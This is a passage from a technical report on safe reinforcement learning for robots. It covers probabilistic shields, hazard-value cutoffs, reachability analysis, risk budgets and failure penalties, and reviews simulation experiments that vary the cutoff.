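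Using hazard values for the filtered policy does not resolve this case. If the filter permits all 20 repetitions, the first has a hazard value of 0.64 and should not pass, but if the filter refuses every repetition after the first, the first has a value of 0.05 and should pass. Lee and colleagues found the same instability.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) proves that a run stays within its tolerance if the cutoffs at each step add up to no more than that tolerance and the fallback policy meets the tolerance from every start state.

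Researchers in formal verification, who prove properties of systems mathematically, call such filters shields. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that shields which test each action against a fixed threshold do not guarantee any safety. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of states, actions and transition probabilities.) Whether an action is acceptable can depend on the risks the robot took earlier. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about the usual shield, which has no memory and so ignores accumulated risk.

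Memory helps, but Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both keep every policy within a tolerance and leave every acceptable policy unchanged. In their example, a robot is equally likely to end up in either of two places, and the tolerance is a 50% chance of failure. Each place has one harmless action and one that leads to certain failure. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one place meets the tolerance, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. The shield observes only the place where the robot ended up. To be safe, it must block the fatal action in at least one place, which interferes with the acceptable policy that takes that action only there.

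A shield must therefore make some assumption about the branches the run did not take. Heck and colleagues' pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour on those branches, and their optimistic shield assumes the safest. In their experiments, pessimistic shields permitted the same actions as shields that tolerate no risk at all. Optimistic shields blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, and their safety guarantee is weaker.

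### Worst-case safety and the margin

With a cutoff of zero, risk does not accumulate over repeated actions. If each of 20 actions leaves the fallback policy with no chance of failing, it still has no chance of failing after all 20. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the worst-case theory behind peak harm, relies on this fact.

The calculation starts from a margin function, usually the distance to the nearest failure state, with negative values inside the failure set. The value of a state is the smallest margin over the rest of the run when the controller tries to maximize that margin and the disturbance minimizes it. According to *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a negative value means that the robot will fail whatever it does. The states with a value of zero or more form the safe set. Peak harm uses the opposite sign, so larger values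 are worse.

Suppose a car is 12 metres from a wall and travelling at 10 metres per second. If it can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it stops in 10 metres and the value is 2 metres. If the worst road surface in the model reduces the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 12.5 metres to stop. The value is then −0.5 metres, and the car is already outside the safe set.

A filter can let the task policy run unchanged while the value is positive. When the value reaches zero, the filter in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) picks the safe control closest to the task policy's choice. Engineers can also make the filter act earlier by setting a positive cutoff, and a higher cutoff makes the robot more cautious. The cutoff has the units of the margin function, here metres, and does not correspond to any particular failure probability.

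With an exact value and continuous checks, a cutoff of zero would be enough. But a real controller checks at intervals, and a car moving at 10 metres per second with ten checks per second travels a metre between them. Discounting is another reason to set the cutoff above zero. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a recursion that mixes the present distance from the failure set with the future distance, and it identifies the true safe set only as the discount approaches 1. Suppose the discount is 0.9 and a robot is 5 units from the failure set, will still be 5 units away after one step, and will unavoidably be 1 unit inside it after two. The recursion gives the present state a value of +0.14, so a filter with a cutoff of zero would treat it as safe even though failure is unavoidable.

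*Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) studies deterministic systems without using a discount. An action has a value of 1 if it leads to failure and 0 if it does not. Without the discount, repeated updates are not guaranteed to bring two different initial guesses closer together, so the standard proof that learning converges to a single answer does not apply.

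The classical calculation needs a model of the system and a bound on the disturbances. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Ganai and colleagues' survey puts the practical limit for grid methods at six. With 100 grid points per variable, six variables require a trillion cells. Engineers can train networks to approximate the value for larger systems, but the guarantee then depends on the errors in the estimates.

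### Sets of states that meet a tolerance

A set of safe states can also allow for some risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications* (Huh and Yang, 2020) defines the maximal safe set at tolerance α as all states from which some policy fails with probability at most α, so no policy can meet the tolerance from a state outside the set. On the slippery ground near the cliff, the set for a 5% tolerance consists of every position at least 8 cells from the edge.

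The robot is not free to wander inside this set, because whether a state belongs to it depends on what the safest policy would do from that state. A robot that repeatedly walks to the boundary and retreats takes the same risk each time.

Huh and Yang therefore restrict how the policy may change during learning. They start from a policy that is already safe and calculate its failure probability and expected remaining steps from each state. They spread the unused tolerance over those steps as a small allowance per step, then add the expected total allowance to the failure probability. The result is a Lyapunov function, an upper bound on risk that never exceeds α inside the current safe set. At every step under the next policy, the probability of failing at that step plus the expected bound afterwards may not exceed the current bound. Applying this condition repeatedly shows that the new policy's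 failure probability is at most α.

Each policy's safe set then contains the previous policy's, and with exact values the sets grow towards the maximal set. The proof covers finite lists of states and actions. For neural networks, Huh and Yang replace the condition with a penalty, which does not strictly enforce it. Their method also searches for the safest policy, so an engineer still has to find one that reaches the goal.

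Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the probability that a run from a given state will ever violate a constraint, which is that state's hazard value. Their system, RESPO, uses this probability as a weight in training instead of comparing it with a cutoff. Where the safest policy has no chance of a violation, the robot must maximize its reward without violating a constraint. Where a violation is certain, training minimizes the total discounted cost of violations. If the probability of a violation is 0.3, training gives a weight of 0.7 to reward and 0.3 to reducing violations.

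If the world is deterministic and the discount factor is close enough to 1, the best policy under this scheme returns to the violation-free states whenever some policy can. Ganai, Gong and colleagues also prove that training converges to a locally optimal policy, under conditions on learning rates, smoothness and the existence of violation-free policies. Their formula contains no risk tolerance, so a designer cannot use it to require that at most 5% of runs fail.

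### Shields that carry the remaining allowance

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve the problem of repeated risk by making the remaining risk allowance part of the robot's state. Their method works as follows:

1. For every state, calculate an upper bound on the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve.
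2. Start the run with an allowance equal to the risk tolerance.
3. With each action, assign a new allowance to every state that might follow. The average of these, weighted by probability, may not exceed the present allowance, and none may be lower than the bound for its state.

The bound in step 1 comes from value iteration, which applies the hazard recursion repeatedly until the values settle. The ordinary version starts from zero and approaches the true values from below, so stopping early makes states look safer than they are. Sound value iteration also gives an upper bound, within an error the user chooses.

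The repeated action with a 5% risk shows the effect. A failure state always needs an allowance of 1, so taking the action once uses 0.05 × 1 of the robot's allowance. With a tolerance of 5%, that is the whole allowance, so a robot that survives has none left and cannot take the action again. With a tolerance of 10%, a robot that survives has an allowance of 0.053 and can take the action once more, for a total risk of 9.75%.

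Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that chooses actions from the robot's state and current allowance keeps the undiscounted failure probability within the tolerance. This includes the untrained policies at the start of learning. They also prove that, with exact bounds, the best policy under the shield is the best of all policies that meet the tolerance. The shield can choose between actions at random, so it could produce the mixture of middle and long routes that a fixed cutoff at the fork could not.

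These guarantees require knowing the transition probabilities that matter for safety, and the larger state slows learning. In two grid worlds with lava and a tolerance of 1%, the shielded agent learned to reach the goal almost every time, but it took much longer to learn than an unshielded agent, which walked straight ahead. *ProSh* (2025) removes the need for a known model by learning a critic for the backup policy. Its guarantee depends on that critic's accuracy, and its theoretical results cover only deterministic environments.

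### When no risk is acceptable

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) consider a tolerance of exactly zero in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*. Their barrier function gives an action the value 0 if some later policy can avoid all damage with certainty, and minus infinity if none can. The robot may take only actions with the value 0.

This makes learning simpler, because nobody has to estimate a probability. A single accident rules out the action that caused it. A state in which every action is ruled out is unsafe, and so is any action that might lead there. The method never rules out a safe action, but accidents during training are unavoidable.

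Castellano and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected number of trials needed to find every unsafe action. For S states and A actions, the limit is (L + 1) × SA/ρ × ln(SA + 1), where ρ is a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities and L is the longest delay before damage can show. With 100 states, 4 actions and a delay of 5 steps, the limit is about 144,000 trials if ρ is 0.1 and about 14 million if ρ is 0.001.

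The table compares the methods on the assumption that their calculations are exact.

| Method | What it needs | Guarantee | Goals and actions it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQRL | An exact critic for the filtered policy | Discounted failure probability at most the cutoff | Routes with a discounted hazard value above the cutoff |
| Recursive constraints | Transition probabilities | Permitted actions that settle and pass at every horizon | Some actions that the final policy would have made safe |
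| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | A model and a bound on disturbances | No failure while disturbances stay within the bound | Any goal that the worst disturbance could block |
| Huh and Yang | A safe starting policy and sampled runs | Failure probability at most α from every state in the current safe set | Goals that need a start outside the safe set |
| RESPO | Sampled runs | Convergence to a local optimum | Risky short cuts, wherever a violation-free policy exists |
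| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Transition probabilities that matter for safety | Undiscounted failure probability within the tolerance | Only goals that no policy within the tolerance can reach |
| Castellano and colleagues | Trials of any chosen state and action | Discovery of every unsafe action in finite expected time | Every goal that involves any risk |

The main objection to zero-risk rules is that they can leave the robot with nothing useful to do. Heck and colleagues note that classical shields block any action that could later lead to failure, however small the probability, and so may block most actions. Ganai, Gong and colleagues call a zero-risk definition too conservative for random environments, because even the best policy has some chance of failure in many states. In the slippery cliff example, the probability of falling from distance d is (2/3)^d, which is never zero,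 so every action has a barrier value of minus infinity and the robot has no permitted action at any distance.

Castellano and colleagues also allow a fixed number of damaging events per run and add the count so far to the state. This could suit a robot that can survive a few such events, but it does not help when the first failure ends the run.

An engineer could also limit the disturbances that the guarantee has to cover, for example by assuming that slips near the cliff never carry the robot 12 cells closer to the edge than where it began its retreat. Every position at least 12 cells away then counts as perfectly safe. The assumption is false in about 0.8% of retreats from 12 cells, and the robot falls in exactly those cases. The worst-case rule therefore permits the same positions as a cutoff of 0.01, and the engineer has chosen a risk tolerance by choosing the bound.

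## Deriving a cutoff from the cost of failure or a total risk budget

The guarantees above assume a given risk tolerance, and most don't include a way to convert it into a cutoff. A designer can set the cutoff by weighing a penalty for failure against the extra steps of a detour, or by treating the tolerance as a budget and dividing it over the run.

### The price that a cutoff implies

Suppose a fall puts the robot out of service for 10 minutes and each step takes 10 seconds. A fall then costs as much time as 60 steps. The best route minimizes n + K × p, where n is the number of steps, p is the failure probability and K is the price of a failure, measured in steps. For the three routes at the fork, the totals are:

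| Route | K = 20 | K = 60 | K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (4 steps, 18.5% risk) | 7.7 | 15.1 | 41.1 |
| Middle (8 steps, 7.7% risk) | 9.5 | 12.6 | 23.5 |
| Long (14 steps, 1.4% risk) | 14.3 | 14.8 | 16.8 |

The short route has the lowest total when the penalty for a fall is below about 37 steps, the middle route when it is between about 37 and 95, and the long route when it is higher. Each cutoff therefore implies a range for the penalty. A cutoff of 0.2 selects the short route, which implies a penalty below about 37 steps, while 0.1 implies one between about 37 and 95, and 0.05 implies one above about 95. A cutoff of 0.2 is probably a mistake for a robot that takes a day to repair after a fall.

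Clearance around the round pit can vary smoothly, so each cutoff implies a single value for the extra path length worth accepting to avoid one fall. One more unit of clearance lengthens the path by 2·arcsin(R/20) and lowers the probability of falling by about 0.405 times its current value. The implied value is the increase in path length divided by the decrease in probability, if the robot faces the fall probability once per trip.

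| Cutoff | Clearance | Implied price of a fall, in units of path length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.05 | 8 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 12 | 496 |
| 0.001 | 18 | 11,450 |

From the first row to the last, the cutoff falls by a factor of 200 and the implied price rises by a factor of about 1,500.

The same cutoff can also imply very different penalties for a fall on different trips. If the start and the goal are 400 units apart instead of 40, keeping a large clearance adds little to the path, and a cutoff of 0.05 implies a penalty of only 6. A robot that makes both trips equally often would do better with the same penalty for both. With a penalty of about 32, it keeps a clearance of 6.6 on the short trip and 11.4 on the long one. It falls as often in total as it would with a clearance of 8 on both, but the two detours together add 4.7 units instead of 5.6. The saving comes from accepting a 6.8%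 risk on the short trip, which a 5% limit on every trip would rule out.

Geibel and Wysotzki objected to weighing human lives against a plant's yield, but a cutoff still implies how much yield a life is worth. A limit on failures does have a practical advantage, because anyone can check it by counting failures.

### The price as a Lagrange multiplier

A constrained Markov decision process is a decision problem with a limit on the expected total of some quantity, here the failure probability p. The task is to minimize the expected length n while keeping p at or below the risk tolerance δ.

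The standard method replaces the limit with a penalty term, so the objective becomes n + λ(p − δ), where λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed λ, λδ is the same for every policy, so minimizing this objective is the same as minimizing n + λp, and λ is the penalty for failure.

For any policy within the tolerance, p − δ is zero or negative, so the extra term cannot raise its total. The lowest total over all policies is therefore at most the length of the shortest policy that meets the tolerance. The dual problem is to find the λ that makes this lower bound as high as possible. At the fork with a tolerance of 5%, the bound is highest when λ is about 95 steps, where it equals 10.6 steps. The shortest single route within the tolerance takes 14 steps.

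Choosing between policies at random closes this gap. If the robot picks one of two policies at random before it sets off, its expected route length and failure probability are weighted averages of the two policies' values. On a graph of risk against length, the mixture lies on the straight line between the two policies. The best trade-off curve is convex because it never rises above the line between any two of its points, which mixtures can reach. The earlier mixture, which takes the middle route in 57% of runs and the long route in the rest, averages 10.6 steps and so matches the bound.

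The same argument applies to the riskier version of the middle route, which had a 12.1% chance of failure and would not be chosen under any failure penalty. A random mixture of the short and long routes with the same average risk takes 7.8 steps on average, slightly fewer than the middle route's 8, so a planner that can randomize does not need the middle route.

Geibel and Wysotzki's weighted search maximizes ξV − ρ, where V is expected reward and ρ is the probability of failure, so a weight of ξ counts each failure as a loss of 1/ξ units of reward. They tested the method on a 6-by-6 grid where 21% of moves went astray, reaching a goal earned a reward of 1, and the risk limit was 0.13. The search stopped at a weight of 0.64, which counts each failure as a loss of about 1.6 goals. Minimizing risk reduced reward only slightly on this grid. Averaged over start states, the policy with the lowest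 risk had an expected discounted reward of 0.442, compared with 0.46 for the policy that ignored risk.

### Objections to random choice

The mixture of routes meets the 5% tolerance only on average. In the 57% of runs that use the middle route, the risk is 7.7%. This hardly matters for a warehouse that replaces fallen robots, because five falls in a hundred runs cost the same however the risk is spread. But a passenger who learns that the draw picked the middle route could reasonably object. If each run must meet the tolerance once its route is drawn, the mixture is not allowed, and the long route is the best choice.

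Geibel and Wysotzki considered only deterministic policies, partly to keep the agent's behaviour predictable. They also cite a result that some optimal policy makes a random choice in at most one state, and only between two actions, when there is a single risk limit, a fixed start state and equal discount factors for reward and risk.

Khonji (2023), in *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs*, notes that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even for a two-step plan, while efficient algorithms exist for randomized policies. A deterministic policy cannot randomize a choice to use up the risk budget exactly, so it has to fit whole choices into the budget, like items into a knapsack. Khonji's algorithm rounds rewards to a limited set of values and records the lowest failure probability that achieves each value from each state. The resulting policy meets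 the risk limit and earns at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best possible reward, for any ε the user picks. The method requires that, at any time, only a few states can lead to the same later states.

Even the correct failure penalty does not single out the right mixture of routes. With a penalty of about 95 steps, the middle and long routes have the same penalized total, 15.3, and so does every mixture of them. A learning algorithm that minimizes this total may settle on the middle route in every run and exceed the tolerance. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) show the same problem in *Safe Value Functions*, using a choice between a safe action and a fatal one that earns a reward. The best policy within their risk limit takes the fatal action with probability 0.1. Only one penalty makes that policy optimal, and at that penalty every probability of taking the fatal action scores equally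 well. They conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks that allow some risk.

Many algorithms adjust the penalty for failure during training, raising it when failures exceed the tolerance and lowering it otherwise. At the fork, the penalty would oscillate around 95, and the robot would switch between the two routes. If the steps are small enough, the increases and decreases balance when the robot takes the middle route in 57% of rounds. The mix of routes averaged over training is then correct, but the policy from the last round takes only one of them.

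### Sharing a risk budget over the run

The simplest budget divides the tolerance equally among the steps. A tolerance of 5% over 20 steps allows 0.25% per step. The probability of failing at some step cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities for the individual steps, so the run stays within 5% even if the risks are correlated. If they are independent and every step uses its full share, the total risk is 4.9%.

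Goodall and Belardinelli use this sum to bound the risk of a filter with a fallback policy. Let t be the last step at which the task policy acts. The filter's test at that step ensured that the fallback policy's probability of failing afterwards was below the share for step t. The probability of an earlier failure is at most the sum of the shares for the earlier steps. The total probability of failure is therefore at most the sum of all the shares, which the designer sets equal to the tolerance.

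Equal shares leave much of the budget unused when the danger is concentrated in one place. Suppose 19 of the 20 steps are safe and one crosses a plank with a 4% risk. The whole run is within the 5% tolerance, but the filter blocks the plank because 0.04 exceeds the step's share of 0.0025. Longer runs make this worse because each share is smaller, only 0.00005 over 1,000 steps.

The robot can avoid this waste by carrying its unspent budget as part of its state, as in the shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. Let q be the present allowance and q′ the allowance of a state that might come next. A short induction from the shield's rules shows that the run fails within n steps with probability at most q, whatever n is:

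1. For n = 0, a run that has not failed has a failure probability of 0, which is at most q. A run already in a failure state has an allowance of 1.
2. Suppose the claim holds for n steps. After one action, the run is in some next state with allowance q′, and it fails within n more steps with probability at most q′.
3. The average of the q′ is at most q, so the run fails within n + 1 steps with probability at most q.

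The bound holds for every n, so it holds for the whole run.

The shield can also move risk allowance from one branch to another. Suppose a door is open in half of all runs, and the robot then reaches its goal in 6 steps without risk. In the other half, the door is shut and the robot must use the fork with three routes. If both branches have an allowance of 5%, the robot takes the long route at the fork and averages 10 steps. If the shield instead allows no risk when the door is open and 10% at the fork, the robot can take the middle route. The average then falls to 7 steps, with an overall risk of 3.9%.

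A fixed penalty per failure requires no such memory. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) shows that the ordinary recursion over states works if the penalty for violating the mission's risk limit commutes with averaging over random outcomes, meaning that the average of the penalties equals the penalty on the average risk. A fixed penalty per failure meets this condition, but a penalty that applies only above a 5% risk limit does not. If two equally likely branches have risks of 0 and 10%, their average risk of 5% incurs no penalty, but the 10% branch does, so the average of the penalties is above zero.

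In Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield, only avoidable risk counts against the budget. Each choice uses up an amount equal to the increase it causes in the lowest achievable failure probability, multiplied by the probability of reaching that point. One of their examples has three steps. On each of the first two, the robot can choose between a safe action and one with a 10% risk, and the last carries an unavoidable 10% risk. If the tolerance is 20%, the budget for avoidable risk is 10%. The shield permits a risky first action, which uses 9%, but then blocks a risky second action, which would use another 8.1% and exceed the budget.

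Heck and colleagues also build shields from a log of past runs, and these provide the full guarantee that the optimistic shield lacks. At first the shield permits only the safest actions. The algorithm then goes through the log and adds each recorded choice if the most dangerous policy the shield would then allow still meets the tolerance. The order of the log matters because an early entry of little value can use up risk allowance that a more useful later entry needs. The shield can be extended between runs, but extending it at every step of a run can allow unsafe policies, because each branch could then use the same allowance.

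Planning with a total risk budget can take too long to be practical, because the best action in one state depends on how much risk the policy takes everywhere else. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, derive a risk limit that applies to each history of states separately and still guarantees that the policy stays within the total budget. Their planner ran tens to hundreds of times faster than linear programming, and its policies were a few percent worse than optimal on average. It solved a problem with more than 10¹³ states in three minutes.

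### How large a penalty must be

Many designers subtract a large penalty from the reward when the robot fails. Massiani and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic world, any penalty above some finite threshold makes every optimal policy avoid failure wherever possible, and that these policies are the best among the safe ones. The proof assumes a limit on how long the robot can continue once failure is unavoidable.

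Discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives late, so the required penalty grows with 1/γ^T, where γ is the discount factor and T is the longest delay before failure. With γ = 0.9, this factor is 2.9 for a delay of 10 steps and 194 for 50 steps. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot loses 1 point per second while on a shelf, gains 1 point per second while falling and breaks on landing. With their settings, the penalty must exceed 4.4 for a one-second fall, 39 for a three-second fall and 295 for a five-second fall.

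The ordinary rewards also affect the required penalty. In a simulated satellite task, any penalty above zero was enough when the satellite earned a reward of 1 only at the target orbit. The required penalty rose to 111 when the satellite earned the reward for being near the right height at any speed, even in states where a crash was unavoidable. It was 136 when the designers instead subtracted reward for high speed and thrust.

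A large enough penalty for failure also lets the ordinary value function serve as a safety test, because every safe state then has a higher value than every doomed one. The designer still has to choose a cutoff between the two groups. For the satellite, a cutoff of zero worked when all rewards were positive. When the reward function penalized speed and thrust, the cutoff had to lie between −4.54 and −4.53, and a cutoff of zero would have classed many safe states as unsafe. A designer who does not know the safe states in advance is unlikely to find such a narrow range.

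Massiani and colleagues' theorem covers only deterministic environments. For stochastic ones, *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) proposes a penalty that makes the optimal policy minimize the probability of failure. The penalty is the difference between the largest and smallest rewards per step, multiplied by D/C. D, the diameter, is the longest expected time to the end of a run under any policy. C, the controllability, is the smallest difference in success probability between any two policies, with each pair compared in the state where their success probabilities differ most. The penalty is therefore larger when runs are longer or when actions have less influence on the outcome.

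At the fork with three routes and a cost of 1 per step, the formula gives a penalty of about 220 steps, but any penalty above about 95 is enough to select the long route. The fork is therefore a counterexample to Nangue Tasse and colleagues' claim that every penalty smaller than theirs produces an unsafe policy. In their own experiments, a smaller penalty based on controllability alone also gave safe policies in some versions of a four-state test problem. The formula is better understood as giving a penalty that is sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

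An unnecessarily large penalty slows learning, as Nangue Tasse and colleagues found in a grid with a lava pit. D and C are hard to measure, so their algorithm sets the penalty to the gap between the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated so far. On a simulated robot task where any collision ended the run, agents trained this way failed far less often than those trained with three standard methods, but earned lower rewards. The penalty is always set to minimize the failure rate, so a team that accepts failure in 5% of runs cannot use it to get a shorter path.

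### Reaching the goal at minimum cost

A robot that stands still may have a hazard value of zero, but it never finishes its task. Minimum-cost reach-avoid problems therefore require the robot to reach a goal without entering a failure state. Among the policies that do this, the solution is the one that minimizes a running cost such as energy.

*Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) solves the deterministic version by adding a cost budget to the state. The budget shrinks with every action, and a separate flag records whether the robot has ever failed. A run succeeds if the robot reaches the goal without failing or overspending the budget. The minimum cost is the smallest starting budget with which the robot can succeed. In simulations, the method reached the goal about as often as existing ones, with cumulative costs up to 57% lower.

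When outcomes are random, no budget may be large enough to guarantee success. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires the robot to succeed with at least a chosen probability. The robot minimizes expected cost where it can meet that requirement, and otherwise tries to raise its chance of success. Failure here includes never reaching the goal, so requiring a success probability of 0.95 is stricter than limiting falls to 5%.

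Their method estimates the success probability with a discounted value. Discounting successes makes an action look less safe than it is, so the value is a lower bound on the probability of success. Discounting failures would make the action look safer than it is. The bound becomes very loose over long runs. At a discount of 0.99, certain success after 100 steps has a value of only 0.37. Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the average discount over successful runs. The corrected figure is more accurate on a small grid world, but it is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

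The required probability is therefore a setting to tune. In a simulated hopping task with 10% action noise, the robot reached the goal in 94% of runs when the required probability was only 0.5. It barely moved when the requirement was zero. With settings between 0.1 and 0.7, it succeeded often at moderate cost. From 0.8 to 1.0, the cost rose sharply with little gain in success. A team would have to measure the success rate at each setting before choosing one, as it would when fitting a cutoff to held-out runs.

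### Limits that the agent has to learn

Sometimes the limit depends on the environment and is unknown in advance. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) gives the examples of a self-driving car on unfamiliar roads and the safe dose of a new drug. In the paper's model, the agent must keep a safety score above a hidden threshold and sees a noisy sample of that threshold after each action.

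The SPOT algorithm averages the recent samples and calculates a margin of error. The strict version adds the margin to the estimate, which probably makes the safety requirement stricter than necessary, while the lax version subtracts it. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of visits to a state and action, but it starts very wide. With 20 steps per run, 100 states, 4 actions, 100,000 runs and 95% confidence, the agent needs about 38,000 visits to the same action at the same step to reduce the margin to 1, on a scale from 0 to 20.

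Zuo and He measure performance by two totals over T runs. Regret is the reward lost compared with the best policy that respects the true threshold, and violation is the shortfall in safety. For both versions, they prove bounds on these totals that grow roughly with the square root of T. Running a hundred times as many runs therefore raises the bound on the total shortfall about tenfold and lowers the bound on the average shortfall per run to about a tenth.

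Safe runs cancel out unsafe ones in the violation total. An agent that stays below the threshold in half its runs and exceeds it by the same amount in the other half has a total of zero. This is acceptable if the limit is an average over runs, but it does not protect the people involved in a single run.

A designer can also blend the two versions by setting the threshold to τ times the lax estimate plus (1 − τ) times the strict one, where τ is between 0 and 1. At τ = 0.5 the margins cancel and the agent uses the plain average of its samples. Zuo and He prove their bounds only for τ = 0 and τ = 1, though they expect the analysis to extend to values in between. They give no rule for choosing τ from a stated risk tolerance.

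## Simulation experiments that vary the cutoff

A team cannot calculate the right cutoff in advance without exact failure probabilities, but it can try several cutoffs in a simulator, where a fall does no damage, and count how often the robot fails and how often it reaches its goal. The published experiments are mostly small, and several compare only two or three values.

### Reading a cutoff together with its discount

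In 2020, Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether the cutoff controls how much risk a robot takes. They used the world with two lava pits, added random noise to the robot's movements and tried two cutoffs. The robot walked round both pits when the cutoff was 0.05 and went straight between them when it was 0.2.

They showed this result as drawn paths and reported that both behaviours were consistent across multiple trials. They did not give the number of trials, the share of runs in which the robot fell at 0.2, or the length of the detour. Even ten runs without a fall would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 26%. Testing only two cutoffs also doesn't show where between 0.05 and 0.2 the robot changes its route, or whether some cutoffs in that range produce a mixture of both behaviours.

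The critic for this task used a safety discount of 0.65, so the cutoffs of 0.05 and 0.2 do not correspond to failure rates of 5% and 20%. At that discount, the three-plank bridge from the running example has a hazard value of 0.125, although the robot falls in 27.1% of crossings. The bridge passes the test at a cutoff of 0.2 and fails it at 0.05, which matches the two routes in the experiment.

The discount also determines how many steps before a failure a cutoff takes effect. If an action makes failure certain k steps later, its hazard value is 0.65 to the power k. A cutoff of 0.2 therefore blocks actions that lead to certain failure within 3 steps, and lowering it to 0.05 extends this to 6 steps.

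Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned the discount and the cutoff separately for each task. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two. The settings are for the version of their system that plans recovery with a learned model, except in the last row, where they ran only the version without that model.

| Task | Safety discount | Cutoff | Refuses certain failure within |
|---|---|---|---|
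| Navigation 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5 steps |
| Navigation 2 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 3 steps |
| Maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 steps |
| Lifting a block | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 0.85 | 0.25 | 8 steps |
| Maze seen through a camera | 0.6 | 0.05 | 5 steps |
| Surgical robot avoiding obstacles | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps |

The highest cutoff is seven times the lowest, but the last column ranges only from 2 to 8 steps. A team that copied the cutoff of 0.35 without its discount could get a very different filter. With the maze's discount of 0.5, for example, the filter would block an action only if failure was certain on the next step.

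Thananjeyan and colleagues also varied the cutoff on the first block-lifting task, where a simulated gripper must pick up a red block without toppling its neighbours. They trained 10 robots at each setting and counted successes and violations throughout training. With the discount held fixed, the robots had relatively few violations and maintained their task performance over a range of cutoffs. Three comparison methods, which penalize risk instead of refusing actions, were more sensitive to the size of their penalty. The best penalty for the simplest one ranged from 20 to 3,000 across the six simulated tasks. Part of that spread comes from differences in the size of the rewards, which do not affect the scale of a cutoff on probability.

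A flat response makes the cutoff easy to set, but it also means lowering the cutoff adds little safety. A possible reason is that 98% of violations on this task occurred while the recovery policy was already in control. The critic had raised the alarm and the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation, so a lower cutoff could help only by raising the alarm earlier. On the task with the moving arm, 27% of violations occurred under the recovery policy. Most of the violations there were missed alarms, and a lower cutoff could have caught some of them.

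### Stricter limits during learning

Bharadhwaj and colleagues varied the tolerance χ, which their system uses to compute a new cutoff in each round of training. They used five simulated tasks and four random seeds. In two tasks, a simple robot or a car has to cross a maze with traps. In two others, a robot arm has to push a block without toppling it or without leaving a marked area. In the last, a four-legged robot has to walk without falling. On every task, a lower tolerance led to fewer failures per run but slower growth in reward.

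The robots still failed quite often when the tolerance was zero. At that setting the formula never gives a cutoff above zero, so the robot nearly always takes the least hazardous of its candidate actions. A stricter cutoff could not have prevented these failures. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute them to the critic's errors early in training, and failures became much rarer after about 500 runs.

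The experiment cannot separate the effect of the filter from the effect of training, because the tolerance both sets the cutoff and determines when training starts to penalize the policy for predicted failures. The cutoff is at most a hundredth of the tolerance, and a neural network is unlikely to distinguish such a small value reliably from zero. Most of the difference in results between tolerances therefore probably came from the penalty.

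Bharadhwaj and colleagues present the slower learning as support for their convergence theorem, which limits how far the policy's reward can be from the best possible. The tolerance appears in that limit as 1 − χ, added to a constant that is about 5,600 at their settings. Raising the tolerance from 0 to 0.1 changes the sum by less than 0.002%. The theorem predicts the right direction, but a difference in learning speed large enough to see on a plot must have another cause. The most likely cause is the weight of the penalty, which multiplies this sum and grows when failures exceed the tolerance.

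*Leave no Trace* (2017) describes an earlier system with a similar control. The robot learns a policy for its task and a reset policy that returns it to the starting position. Before each action, the system estimates how well the reset policy could recover afterwards. If the estimate is below a set minimum, the reset policy takes over. If the reset policy fails, a person has to return the robot, which the paper calls a hard reset. Raising the minimum makes the robot more cautious, which is the opposite of the effect of raising a hazard cutoff.

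In one simulated task, an arm pushes a puck to a target and can knock it out of reach. In another, a running robot can fall off a cliff. The experiments compared three minimums on each task, with five random seeds. On the puck task, a minimum of 80 gave nearly the same reward as lower settings and required 33% fewer hard resets. On the cliff task, a minimum of 10 was enough to avoid 69% of the interventions that standard training would have needed.

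These minimums lie on a scale from 0 to 100 that adds up discounted rewards for being close to the starting state, and they are not probabilities. The reward formula differs between tasks, so a minimum of 80 for the puck is not eight times as cautious as a minimum of 10 for the cliff, and neither number would mean anything on a third task.

### When caution is free and when it stops the task

In an experiment on a small grid, *Leave no Trace* sets the reset reward to 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, so the estimate is a probability of recovery. Raising the minimum probability from 0 to 0.4, which in this report's terms lowers the cutoff on the hazard value from 1 to 0.6, reduced hard resets by 78% and did not increase the number of steps needed to solve the task. Both figures are medians over 10 seeds.

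Caution added no steps because most refusals happened next to the start, where the task policy kept selecting moves into a square with no exit. That square was not on the way to the goal, so avoiding it required no detour. On a bridge between two pits, by contrast, every refusal adds steps.

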